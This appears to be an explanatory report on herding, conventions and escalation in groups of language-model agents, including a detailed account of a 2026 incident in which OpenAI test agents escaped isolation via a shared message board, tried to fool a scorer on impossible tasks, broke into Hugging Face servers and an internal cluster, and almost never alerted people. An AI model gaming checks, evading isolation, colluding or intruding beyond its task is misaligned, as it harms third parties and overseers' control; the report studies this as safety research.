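The best-known experiment on cascades in people is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They split a website's visitors among parallel "worlds" that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Eight worlds showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and one did not. Success was more unequal in the worlds with download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

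Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this design with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have met them in training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. For each model they set up 17 worlds:

| Type of world | Number of worlds | Agents in each | Recommendation counts | Order of titles |
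|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Shown | Random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Shown | Most recommended first |

There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Each agent had an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent took its turn.

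The count could therefore affect an agent twice, when it chose which songs to read and when it judged them. A song that nobody opened could not get a recommendation. This is the same kind of feedback as on an ant trail, with counts in place of pheromone. The agents had no common goal and no reward for agreeing, and unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they could not send one another messages.

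### How far the agents moved from their own judgement

To measure the effect, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. If two songs split the recommendations equally in the independent world but 90–10 under influence, D is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

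All 13 models moved away from their independent judgement under both levels of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. The gap is smaller under strong influence because ordering the songs by popularity raised the models' average divergence by 65%, while these ratios imply that it more than tripled the human figure.

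Under strong influence, the models' average divergence was 1.19. If agents had liked all 48 songs equally on their own, a divergence of that size would be like limiting all the recommendations to about 15 of them.

The outcomes were also hard to predict. Hashemi and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds of the same type, averaged over all songs and pairs of worlds. Under strong influence, the difference was 2.4 percentage points for the average model, which is more than an average song's entire share of 2.1%. When they randomly split the independent world into two halves, the difference was only about 0.3 points.

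Most of this variation came from the first few agents. In Gemma 3 4B's strong-influence worlds, songs' shares among the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with their shares among the 690 that followed. Songs' final shares correlated at only 0.118 with their shares in the independent world. For every model, early choices under strong influence predicted later ones better than the agents' independent judgement did. The same was true for people, but only when the songs were in order of popularity.

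In Music Lab, good songs tended to recover from a bad start. To check for this kind of recovery, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half was closer to the independent ranking. Among the language models, some worlds moved closer to that ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so the experiment could have missed slower corrections.

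### More capable models and the human comparison

More capable models were less susceptible. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the 13 models by a general performance index and by divergence. The rankings had a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation was of borderline statistical significance. Under weak influence, models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do, and under strong influence 3.2 times as far. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, and three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

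These models differ in reasoning ability, size and training, so the experiment can't show which of these helps. A capable model may also resist counts but still be swayed by arguments. Claude Opus 5 changed its position readily in discussion, though it is newer than any model in the song experiment. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but warn that communication, incentives and harder tasks could strengthen social influence.

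Changes to the set-up did not remove the effect. Making the models' output less random slightly increased the average divergence. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced it from 1.19 to 0.75, probably because songs outside the early favourites got more chances.

The ninefold and fourfold figures are much less certain than the finding that the agents herded, because the human and agent experiments differed. People in Music Lab listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to play and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read lyrics, always picked four songs and recommended them. In the human version of the weak-influence worlds, songs appeared in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

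One of the differences probably makes people look more susceptible to popularity than they are. People prefer songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, whereas most of the models showed little such preference. Part of the human response to strong influence was therefore to a song's position rather than its popularity, so the true gap between people and models may be larger than fourfold.

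### Shared habits that no agent started with

The songs differed in appeal, but groups can also develop a strong preference between options that their members find equally good. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both earned 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

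With ten letters to choose from, the groups still settled on a single letter. For three of the four models, this took no more than about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also did it. The groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even though all were equally useful.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause by having agents running Llama 3.1 70B choose between two letters, Q and M. On its first turn, an agent picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and nearly always switched after a mismatch. These rules favour neither letter, and agents still showed no detectable preference on the second turn.

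The bias appeared on the third turn, among agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all the likely histories, the chance of picking M rose to 56%. Every extra M makes it more likely that the next agent will match by playing M, so the group reinforces the bias until everyone agrees. Testing only the model's first move would have missed the bias, because that move was neutral.

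Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups held to a letter by adding agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. In a team with a fragile convention, a single agent that keeps following a faulty instruction might change what everyone does.

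Choosing a letter is harmless, and the models tested are now old. The agents earned points only for matching a partner, so they had no goal for the group as a whole. Still, the same process could turn a slight preference for a workaround into a team's standard practice.

### Why group size matters

A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, October 2025), tested how the bias depends on the number of agents. Running thousands of language models at once was impractical, but with two words and a memory of five turns, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's probability of picking either word for every possible memory, then simulated groups whose choices were drawn from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with the actual models.

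One study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on word pairs prone to social bias, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction sometimes amplified the agents' initial preference and sometimes created one where they had none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. When Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o groups of four sizes on one word pair, the smallest groups chose the stronger word in 63% of runs, and this rose to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The group size needed for the same word to win every time varied widely. Llama needed only two agents with "short" and "tall", while QwQ needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". A few large Llama groups never agreed on a word.

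In a small group, a couple of lucky matches can make either word win before the bias has much effect. In a large group, the lucky matches for each word roughly cancel out, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories determines which word wins. Flint and colleagues' mathematical analysis, which treats the group as infinitely large, predicts the same outcomes. A group of ten agents could therefore pass a safety test several times in a row, even though a group of 10,000 would fail it every time.

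Larger groups are more predictable in the naming game, which seems to contradict the song experiment, where groups of 720 were highly unpredictable. The likely reason for the difference is the order in which agents act. In the naming game, all agents start together, so a larger group makes more early choices and luck has less effect. In the song worlds, agents act one at a time, so only a few make the early choices, however large the group becomes. A team whose agents join a task one after another may therefore stay unpredictable as it grows.

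### Moral verdicts

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion changes what agents consider morally acceptable. They gave moral dilemmas to six models, each working alone or in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgement. Every agent rated the proposed act from 1 to 7, with higher scores indicating greater acceptance of harming a few people to benefit many.

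Groups gave higher ratings than single models. The shift was clear in dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, but ratings did not change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In the personal dilemmas, groups of three raised their ratings by 0.57 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8. If a single model rated an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, a member of a group of three would do so about 43% of the time. Pairs shifted by a similar amount. Gemma 3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

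It isn't clear why this happens. Human groups show a similar shift, which one study cited by Keshmirian and colleagues attributes entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that discussion makes some language models less sensitive to moral rules and others more impartial between people. On a questionnaire that separates these attitudes, five of the six models became significantly more willing to harm someone as a means to an end. The paper reports an increase in impartiality across all models combined, but its separate estimates for five of the six are negative.

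On another questionnaire, however, the only significant increase across all the models was for acts that did the most good and broke no moral rule. The wording of the discussions didn't explain the shift. Emotional language, abstract language and a focus on harm all predict more utilitarian judgements in people, but not in these models. The agents in a group also had six rounds to reconsider, while single models judged alone, so part of the shift may come from longer deliberation. A single model that reviewed its own answer six times would be a better baseline.

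A more utilitarian verdict is not necessarily extreme, since many thoughtful people would sacrifice one person to save five. If a model answering alone gives the act a very low rating, a higher rating after discussion is a move towards the middle of the scale, which is the opposite of group polarisation. The results show that discussion shifted the models' ratings in one direction, but not that the ratings reached the end of the scale.

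The direction of this shift matters more for teams that can act. Designers often give agents fixed rules because they don't trust them to calculate consequences correctly. For example, a hospital that forbids its robots to use fire exits doesn't want them to weigh that rule against delivering more parcels. If discussion makes agents more willing to break such a rule for the greater good, they can go further than the designers intended, even if each decision sounds reasonable. However, the agents were rating imaginary cases, and they may act differently from how they judge.

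### Facts that only one agent knows

Sometimes a team needs to move away from the view all its members started with. For example, four agents might be choosing between two suppliers. All of them know the same two advantages of supplier A. Supplier B has four advantages, but each agent knows only one of them. Every agent therefore counts two points for A and one for B, although the full count is two for A and four for B. Averaging their opinions can only confirm the choice of A. To reach B, the agents have to share what they know, as the three agents did when they discussed skipping the safety test.

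Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. Anthropic tested Claude models on these tasks in groups of four. Each group discussed two options, in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then each agent voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it all.

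If four agents each voted by coin toss, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time. Most of the models therefore did about as well as chance or worse. In human groups, members often fail to mention facts that only they know, or drop them once the others seem to agree. Anthropic compares its results to this pattern but does not report how often each failure occurred.

Language models may be especially likely to drop such facts. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that, on a reasoning task, language models in groups moved more strongly towards their peers' answers than people in groups did. In the model groups, following a wrong majority just once could cancel the benefit of discussion, while following a correct one could make the discussion worthwhile.

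Making agents trust a lone dissenter more would help with hidden profiles but would also make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it must have been better at judging which reports to believe, rather than simply more trusting or more suspicious than the others.

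## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work alone. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, although no person had told them to. In the experiments on social influence, by contrast, researchers decided which agents could see one another's choices.

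The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three are outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research.

### How isolated agents found a common aim

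OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

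ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no solution, because the program cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

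Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They got round their isolation and coordinated by leaving messages in a software service that all of them could reach. On 8 July an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the first such notes by agents to training runs in May. One internal team noticed some of the activity that month. In late June, staff investigating a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but advised that the run could continue. Repairs in early July wiped the board. The leaders handling the repairs did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

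The agents acquired a shared goal through the board. They did not begin with one, because each had its own task and nobody rewarded it for another's success. Within hours, they had a way to obtain the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents began to work on a general way to fool the scorer, which would help every agent with an impossible task.

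Their belief was false because OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They made a correlated error on a very large scale, drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same paper. Newcomers then picked up the error from the message board, where it went uncorrected.

### From 20% to over 90%

The attack began as a side project. PHASEONE10841 had seen a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records of earlier tests, and asked whether anyone had login details.

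| Time (UTC) | Event | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | PHASEONE10841 starts the main board | 76 agents post in the first six hours |
| 10 July, morning | An agent called 38148c finds working login details and posts them | A few agents try to use them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c gets private data out of a Hugging Face server | About 20% of agents on the board take part |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | Another agent has confirmed the method and shared it | Participation climbs quickly |
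| 11 July, afternoon | An agent called JAN183411 runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server | Over 90% have taken part, and about 60% of messages concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | Activity drops sharply |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | The attack ends |

The behaviour grew in scope as well as in the number of agents involved. Each agent's instructions covered one program, but by the end the agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

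OpenAI caused part of the growth on the board by launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. But new arrivals cannot explain the jump from 20% to over 90%, because Wijk and colleagues calculated the higher figure for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They counted any clear contribution, including the search for login details, and some agents may have taken part only briefly. About 90% of 533 is 480, so some 200 of the 700 attackers were outside this group. Many were probably newcomers, who tended to join the attack soon after finding the board.

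The jump resembles the cascades in the song experiment but is weaker evidence of conformity. The agents in that experiment saw only how many others had recommended a song. Those on the message board saw a method that a second agent had tested, and an agent with the same aim would have had reason to try it even if it had no interest in its peers. The jump therefore shows how fast useful news travelled. A single agent was enough to start it, as in the unilateralist's curse.

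### A coordinator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes. Over the next few days, the second agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. These percentages are rough because the investigators used different methods to count the coordinator's assignments and the total.

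The coordinator's influence went beyond its own messages because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, giving one agent the title of chief executive changed little. The coordinator on the message board had no title and no control over the other agents, yet many did what it asked. They wanted a way to pass impossible tasks, which its projects offered, and the notes from PHASEONE10841 gave it a head start over most newcomers.

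JAN183411 and several others directed the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into what the agents called lanes. The first coordinator sent some assignments but did not lead the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test, and seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection. Stopping the first coordinator on 10 July might therefore not have prevented the attack.

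### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's research required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent could run a test that might reveal how the scorer worked, but the test could ruin the agent's run, and only the others would see the result. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily.

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead, and it decided to honour the promise. It is unclear from the record whether it ran the test.

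Many volunteers thought they had little to lose by sacrificing their runs, because they believed that seeing their flag too early had already disqualified them. They were wrong for the same reason as before, since OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted the flag. This shared error gave the agents a reason to attack and also made them more willing to sacrifice their own runs.

News on the board could also discourage risk-taking. On 9 July an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its system, then never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test, and the agents became much more careful about such tests. The agent that had first proposed one of the scorer tests decided its own version was too risky and called it off.

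### Holds, vetoes and a 40-second window

Hundreds of agents worked on the same systems and often got in one another's way, so they developed customs to prevent this. An agent could write HOLD to make others wait, write VETO to block a step, or declare itself the owner of a shared resource.

The customs sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer, another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later thanked the agent. In another case, an agent asked the group for consent to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, using an email account it had no right to use. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

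In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Treating silence as consent protects a group only if the other members have time to respond. Suppose three agents would have objected, and each reads the board once every ten minutes at a random moment. The chance that any of them sees the announcement within 40 seconds is only 19%, whereas all three would see it within ten minutes.

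Some agents also began to treat the absence of a hold as permission. One agent had obtained login details for a cloud service. It noted that no hold applied and that nobody on the board had forbidden using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. The customs had developed to stop agents from spoiling one another's work, and nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face could veto an action.

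Other agents ignored the customs. OpenAI quotes a message in which an agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking its work queue and that requests to pause had no effect. In another example, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent replied "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did. One agent that carried on reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did.

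### Why the activity fell

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the last of the 11 agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably shut the agents down, because nobody on the board had mentioned that so many budgets were about to run out together.

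The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Some waited for access to return, and one reported to the board that its login details no longer worked.

According to OpenAI, agents turned back to the company's own systems after the group lost access to Hugging Face, and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. The escalation was still spreading to new systems, although participation had fallen a week earlier.

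### How far to trust the record

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could read only a fraction of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught these analysts making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and cannot rule out that some of the analysts lied.

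The figure of 1,200 participants is more certain than the figure of 700 attackers, the coordinator's 10% or the findings about the agents' motives. The numbers of agents and messages on the board come largely from simple text searches, but an AI analyst had to judge whether an agent joined the attack, gave an order or wanted to help its peers.

The investigators estimate that their final dataset covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and they matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in it. OpenAI estimated that an earlier selection of about 285 transcripts covered roughly 30%. The investigators substantially revised their report after they received the rest of the dataset.

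OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had no access to the research model. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future.

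*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter account quotes several passages of that reasoning, though only ones the company chose.

Later statements from Hugging Face provide a limited check from the victim's side. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company. Wolf said the security team first saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised from this pattern that it was not an ordinary human attack. This matches the transcripts, in which many agents worked in parallel and sometimes got in one another's way. Wolf also said the agents copied private code but stole no critical information.

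People draw very different lessons from the case. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for the world. In November 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame rightly notes that this is a personal estimate, and that measuring such failures does not show how often catastrophes will occur.

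### Why so many agents joined

OpenAI identifies four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the scorer. They had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every reason each gave, though they did not check its work in detail.

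| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

By this count, far more agents hoped to gain something for their own task than wanted to help others. But peers can influence an agent without being one of its reasons for acting. Other agents had supplied the method, the login details and often the belief that they needed to fool the scorer.

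Impossible tasks do much to explain which agents used the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there. They are not a sufficient explanation, because many agents with such tasks never took part. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198, but only 1,200 agents used the board. Reasoning budget seems to have mattered as well, since OpenAI says that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the incident.

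The participation figures look more alarming than they are because the agents on the board were self-selected. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. They may have followed their peers because doing so justified what they were doing anyway. If there were 20,000 agents in total, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them, so the figure of over 90% is weak evidence of how the rest would have behaved. But selection cannot explain why agents already on the board joined the attack within hours of the breakthrough. Either they had been willing all along and lacked a method, or the other agents persuaded them.

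Training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and believes that the unauthorised messages began when agents carried this habit over to other settings. Such messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The model was also being trained while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate these possibilities. OpenAI plans to teach models to distrust instructions from agents outside approved channels, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, which suggests that the company takes these possibilities seriously.

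Models from another company have behaved similarly. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, observed copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and using accounts that other agents had created. This similarity is consistent with the training explanation, because Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way.

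Several of these explanations can be true at once, but experiments could separate their effects.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer influence | Show randomly chosen agents a board on which others announce an attack but share no methods | They attack more often than agents that see an empty board |
| Selection | Give randomly chosen agents with impossible tasks access to the board | They join less often than agents that found it themselves |
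| Training as subagents | Compare versions of one model from before and after such training | The later version follows strangers' orders more often |
| Impossible tasks | Replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones | Fewer agents look for outside help |

There is also no independent baseline, because Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board. The agents' transcripts do show what each one did before finding the board, so an easy first step would be to count how many had already tried to break into outside systems. New experiments would probably need a different model, since OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

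On the present evidence, impossible tasks and a habit of cheating probably led the agents to the board, where they found a method that few would have discovered alone. The evidence that agents joined simply because others had is weaker, since it consists mainly of remarks in their reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their choices.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson concludes more broadly that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and concedes that the Hugging Face case is mixed evidence for this.

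On formation, Anderson argues that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to seek help. The agents in this case did mostly look for others after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their goal was only to pass a test. Anderson expects that as models improve, agents with the most ambitious goals will get stuck most often. That may be true of solvable tasks, but even a capable agent with a modest goal will get stuck on an impossible task.

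Drift would happen inside a group if its agents occasionally picked up new goals. More ambitious goals should spread best, because they give an agent more reason to influence others. Anderson admits that this group kept to an unambitious goal. However, the agents became willing to do a wider range of things to achieve it. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in the table were interested in shared infrastructure or login details, and OpenAI quotes one agent as saying that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Even so, the first coordinator apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack did not help with the test, which would be odd if it had come to want access for its own sake. A group can therefore escalate a long way without adopting a more ambitious final goal.

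The third process is selection between groups. Anderson argues that anything that destroys rogue groups will leave the most persistent and covert ones, and that these will tend to be more ambitious. His example is that OpenAI wiped the first board without detecting it and agents later built another. But some OpenAI staff had seen the first board, although the leaders in charge of the repairs did not understand its importance. The group that used it did not survive, and new agents started the second board in a new test run, so they could have inherited anything from the first group only through the model's training.

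A single wipe also provides no comparison between groups with different goals. The July test did include a small contest between boards, since agents had started another one about five hours before PHASEONE10841's first message. PHASEONE10841's board attracted far more agents, but nothing in the record suggests that PHASEONE10841 had a more ambitious goal. It had only asked for help with a task it could not solve.

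## Measuring and limiting escalation

Nobody can say how much the agents' contact with each other added to the July attack, because nobody has run the same agents on the same tasks without a message board. Measuring escalation starts with that comparison. An experimenter counts a behaviour in a connected group and in a baseline group whose agents work without contact, then repeats both counts at several group sizes.

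### Separating contact from numbers

Suppose a company suspects that a shared message board makes its coding agents more likely to leave their assigned task. It runs three tests many times over and gets these invented results:

| Arrangement | Runs in which at least one agent leaves its task | Average number that do |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 200 agents without contact | 33% | 0.4 |
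| 200 agents with a board | 33% | 2 |

Without contact between agents, going from one agent to 200 increases departures only because there are more agents. If each agent independently has a 0.2% chance of leaving its task, 200 agents produce 0.4 departures per run on average, and at least one departure in 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or 33%, of runs. Adding the board lets agents influence each other, which raises the average fivefold, to 2. The share of runs with any departure stays at 33%, because in this example contact only leads agents to follow one that has already left its task. A company that recorded only whether a run had any departures would therefore wrongly conclude that the board was harmless.

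The factor of five can also be used to calculate the gain, g, which is the average number of further departures each departure sets off. A first departure starts a chain that averages 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) departures, including the first. An average of five means that g is 0.8, and chains die out because g is below 1. But if every agent reads the board, doubling the group to 400 doubles the number of readers, and g could rise to 1.6. Chains could then keep growing, so the result for 200 agents would be a poor guide to how 400 behave.

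Repeated runs are needed because very different patterns can produce the same average. An average of two departures per run could mean two in every run, or all 200 agents in one run out of 100 and none in the others. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100 event at least once, the company needs about 300 runs. If large groups of agents depart in the same run without having been in contact, that would suggest their errors are correlated.

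Agents can coordinate even when they can't message each other. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public list of offers. These agents were rivals, but a team can coordinate through a shared environment in the same way. A baseline without contact therefore requires giving each agent separate copies of the files, servers and boards, as well as blocking messages.

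### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to look for signs that a group of agents had become a single agent with a goal of its own. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

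Agents that think alike do badly when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 57 and all ten agents guess 6, the total is 60. If they all then guess 5, it is 50. They can alternate between these totals forever unless some of them start to behave differently. In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl measured synergy, which is information that agents' guesses provide together but not separately. If a prize depends on whether two coins match, for example, seeing one coin doesn't help anyone predict the result. His broadest measure is

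S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and I measures in bits how much one quantity helps to predict another. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. Riedl compared the result with those from shuffled records, some of which kept each agent's own pattern but shifted it in time relative to the others. Shuffling is useful when researchers can't rerun a group without contact between the agents.

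Over 600 games with GPT-4.1, the groups had more synergy than the shuffled records. When Riedl told agents to think about what the others might do, their guesses also became more closely tied to the group's next error, but success rates did not differ significantly between the sets of instructions. Only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual 5% threshold for significance, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from combining the games. The method can reveal a tendency in a type of group, but it is unreliable for detecting it in one particular team. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless argues that claims about emergence should be based on this kind of measure.

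The measure can also miss agents acting in unison, which is the behaviour that matters most for escalation. Suppose ten agents all switch between high and low guesses in step. The group's error gives one bit of information about the next error, but so does each agent's guess, so S is 1 − 10 = −9, a very low score. Riedl's separate measure for pairs of agents avoids that subtraction but can miss patterns that involve three or more. All the results come from a single game.

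In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) call a group a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with one goal correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds to changes. To test this, they build a detailed model of the members and a simpler model that replaces them with one agent. They then change something in the detailed model and check whether the matching change in the simpler one leads to the same outcome.

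One experiment simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. When the median vote decided, treating each country as an agent predicted the effect of changes in citizens' preferences with 89% less error than assuming no effect. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the same approach did 9% worse than assuming no effect. Whether a country behaved like an agent therefore depended heavily on its voting rule.

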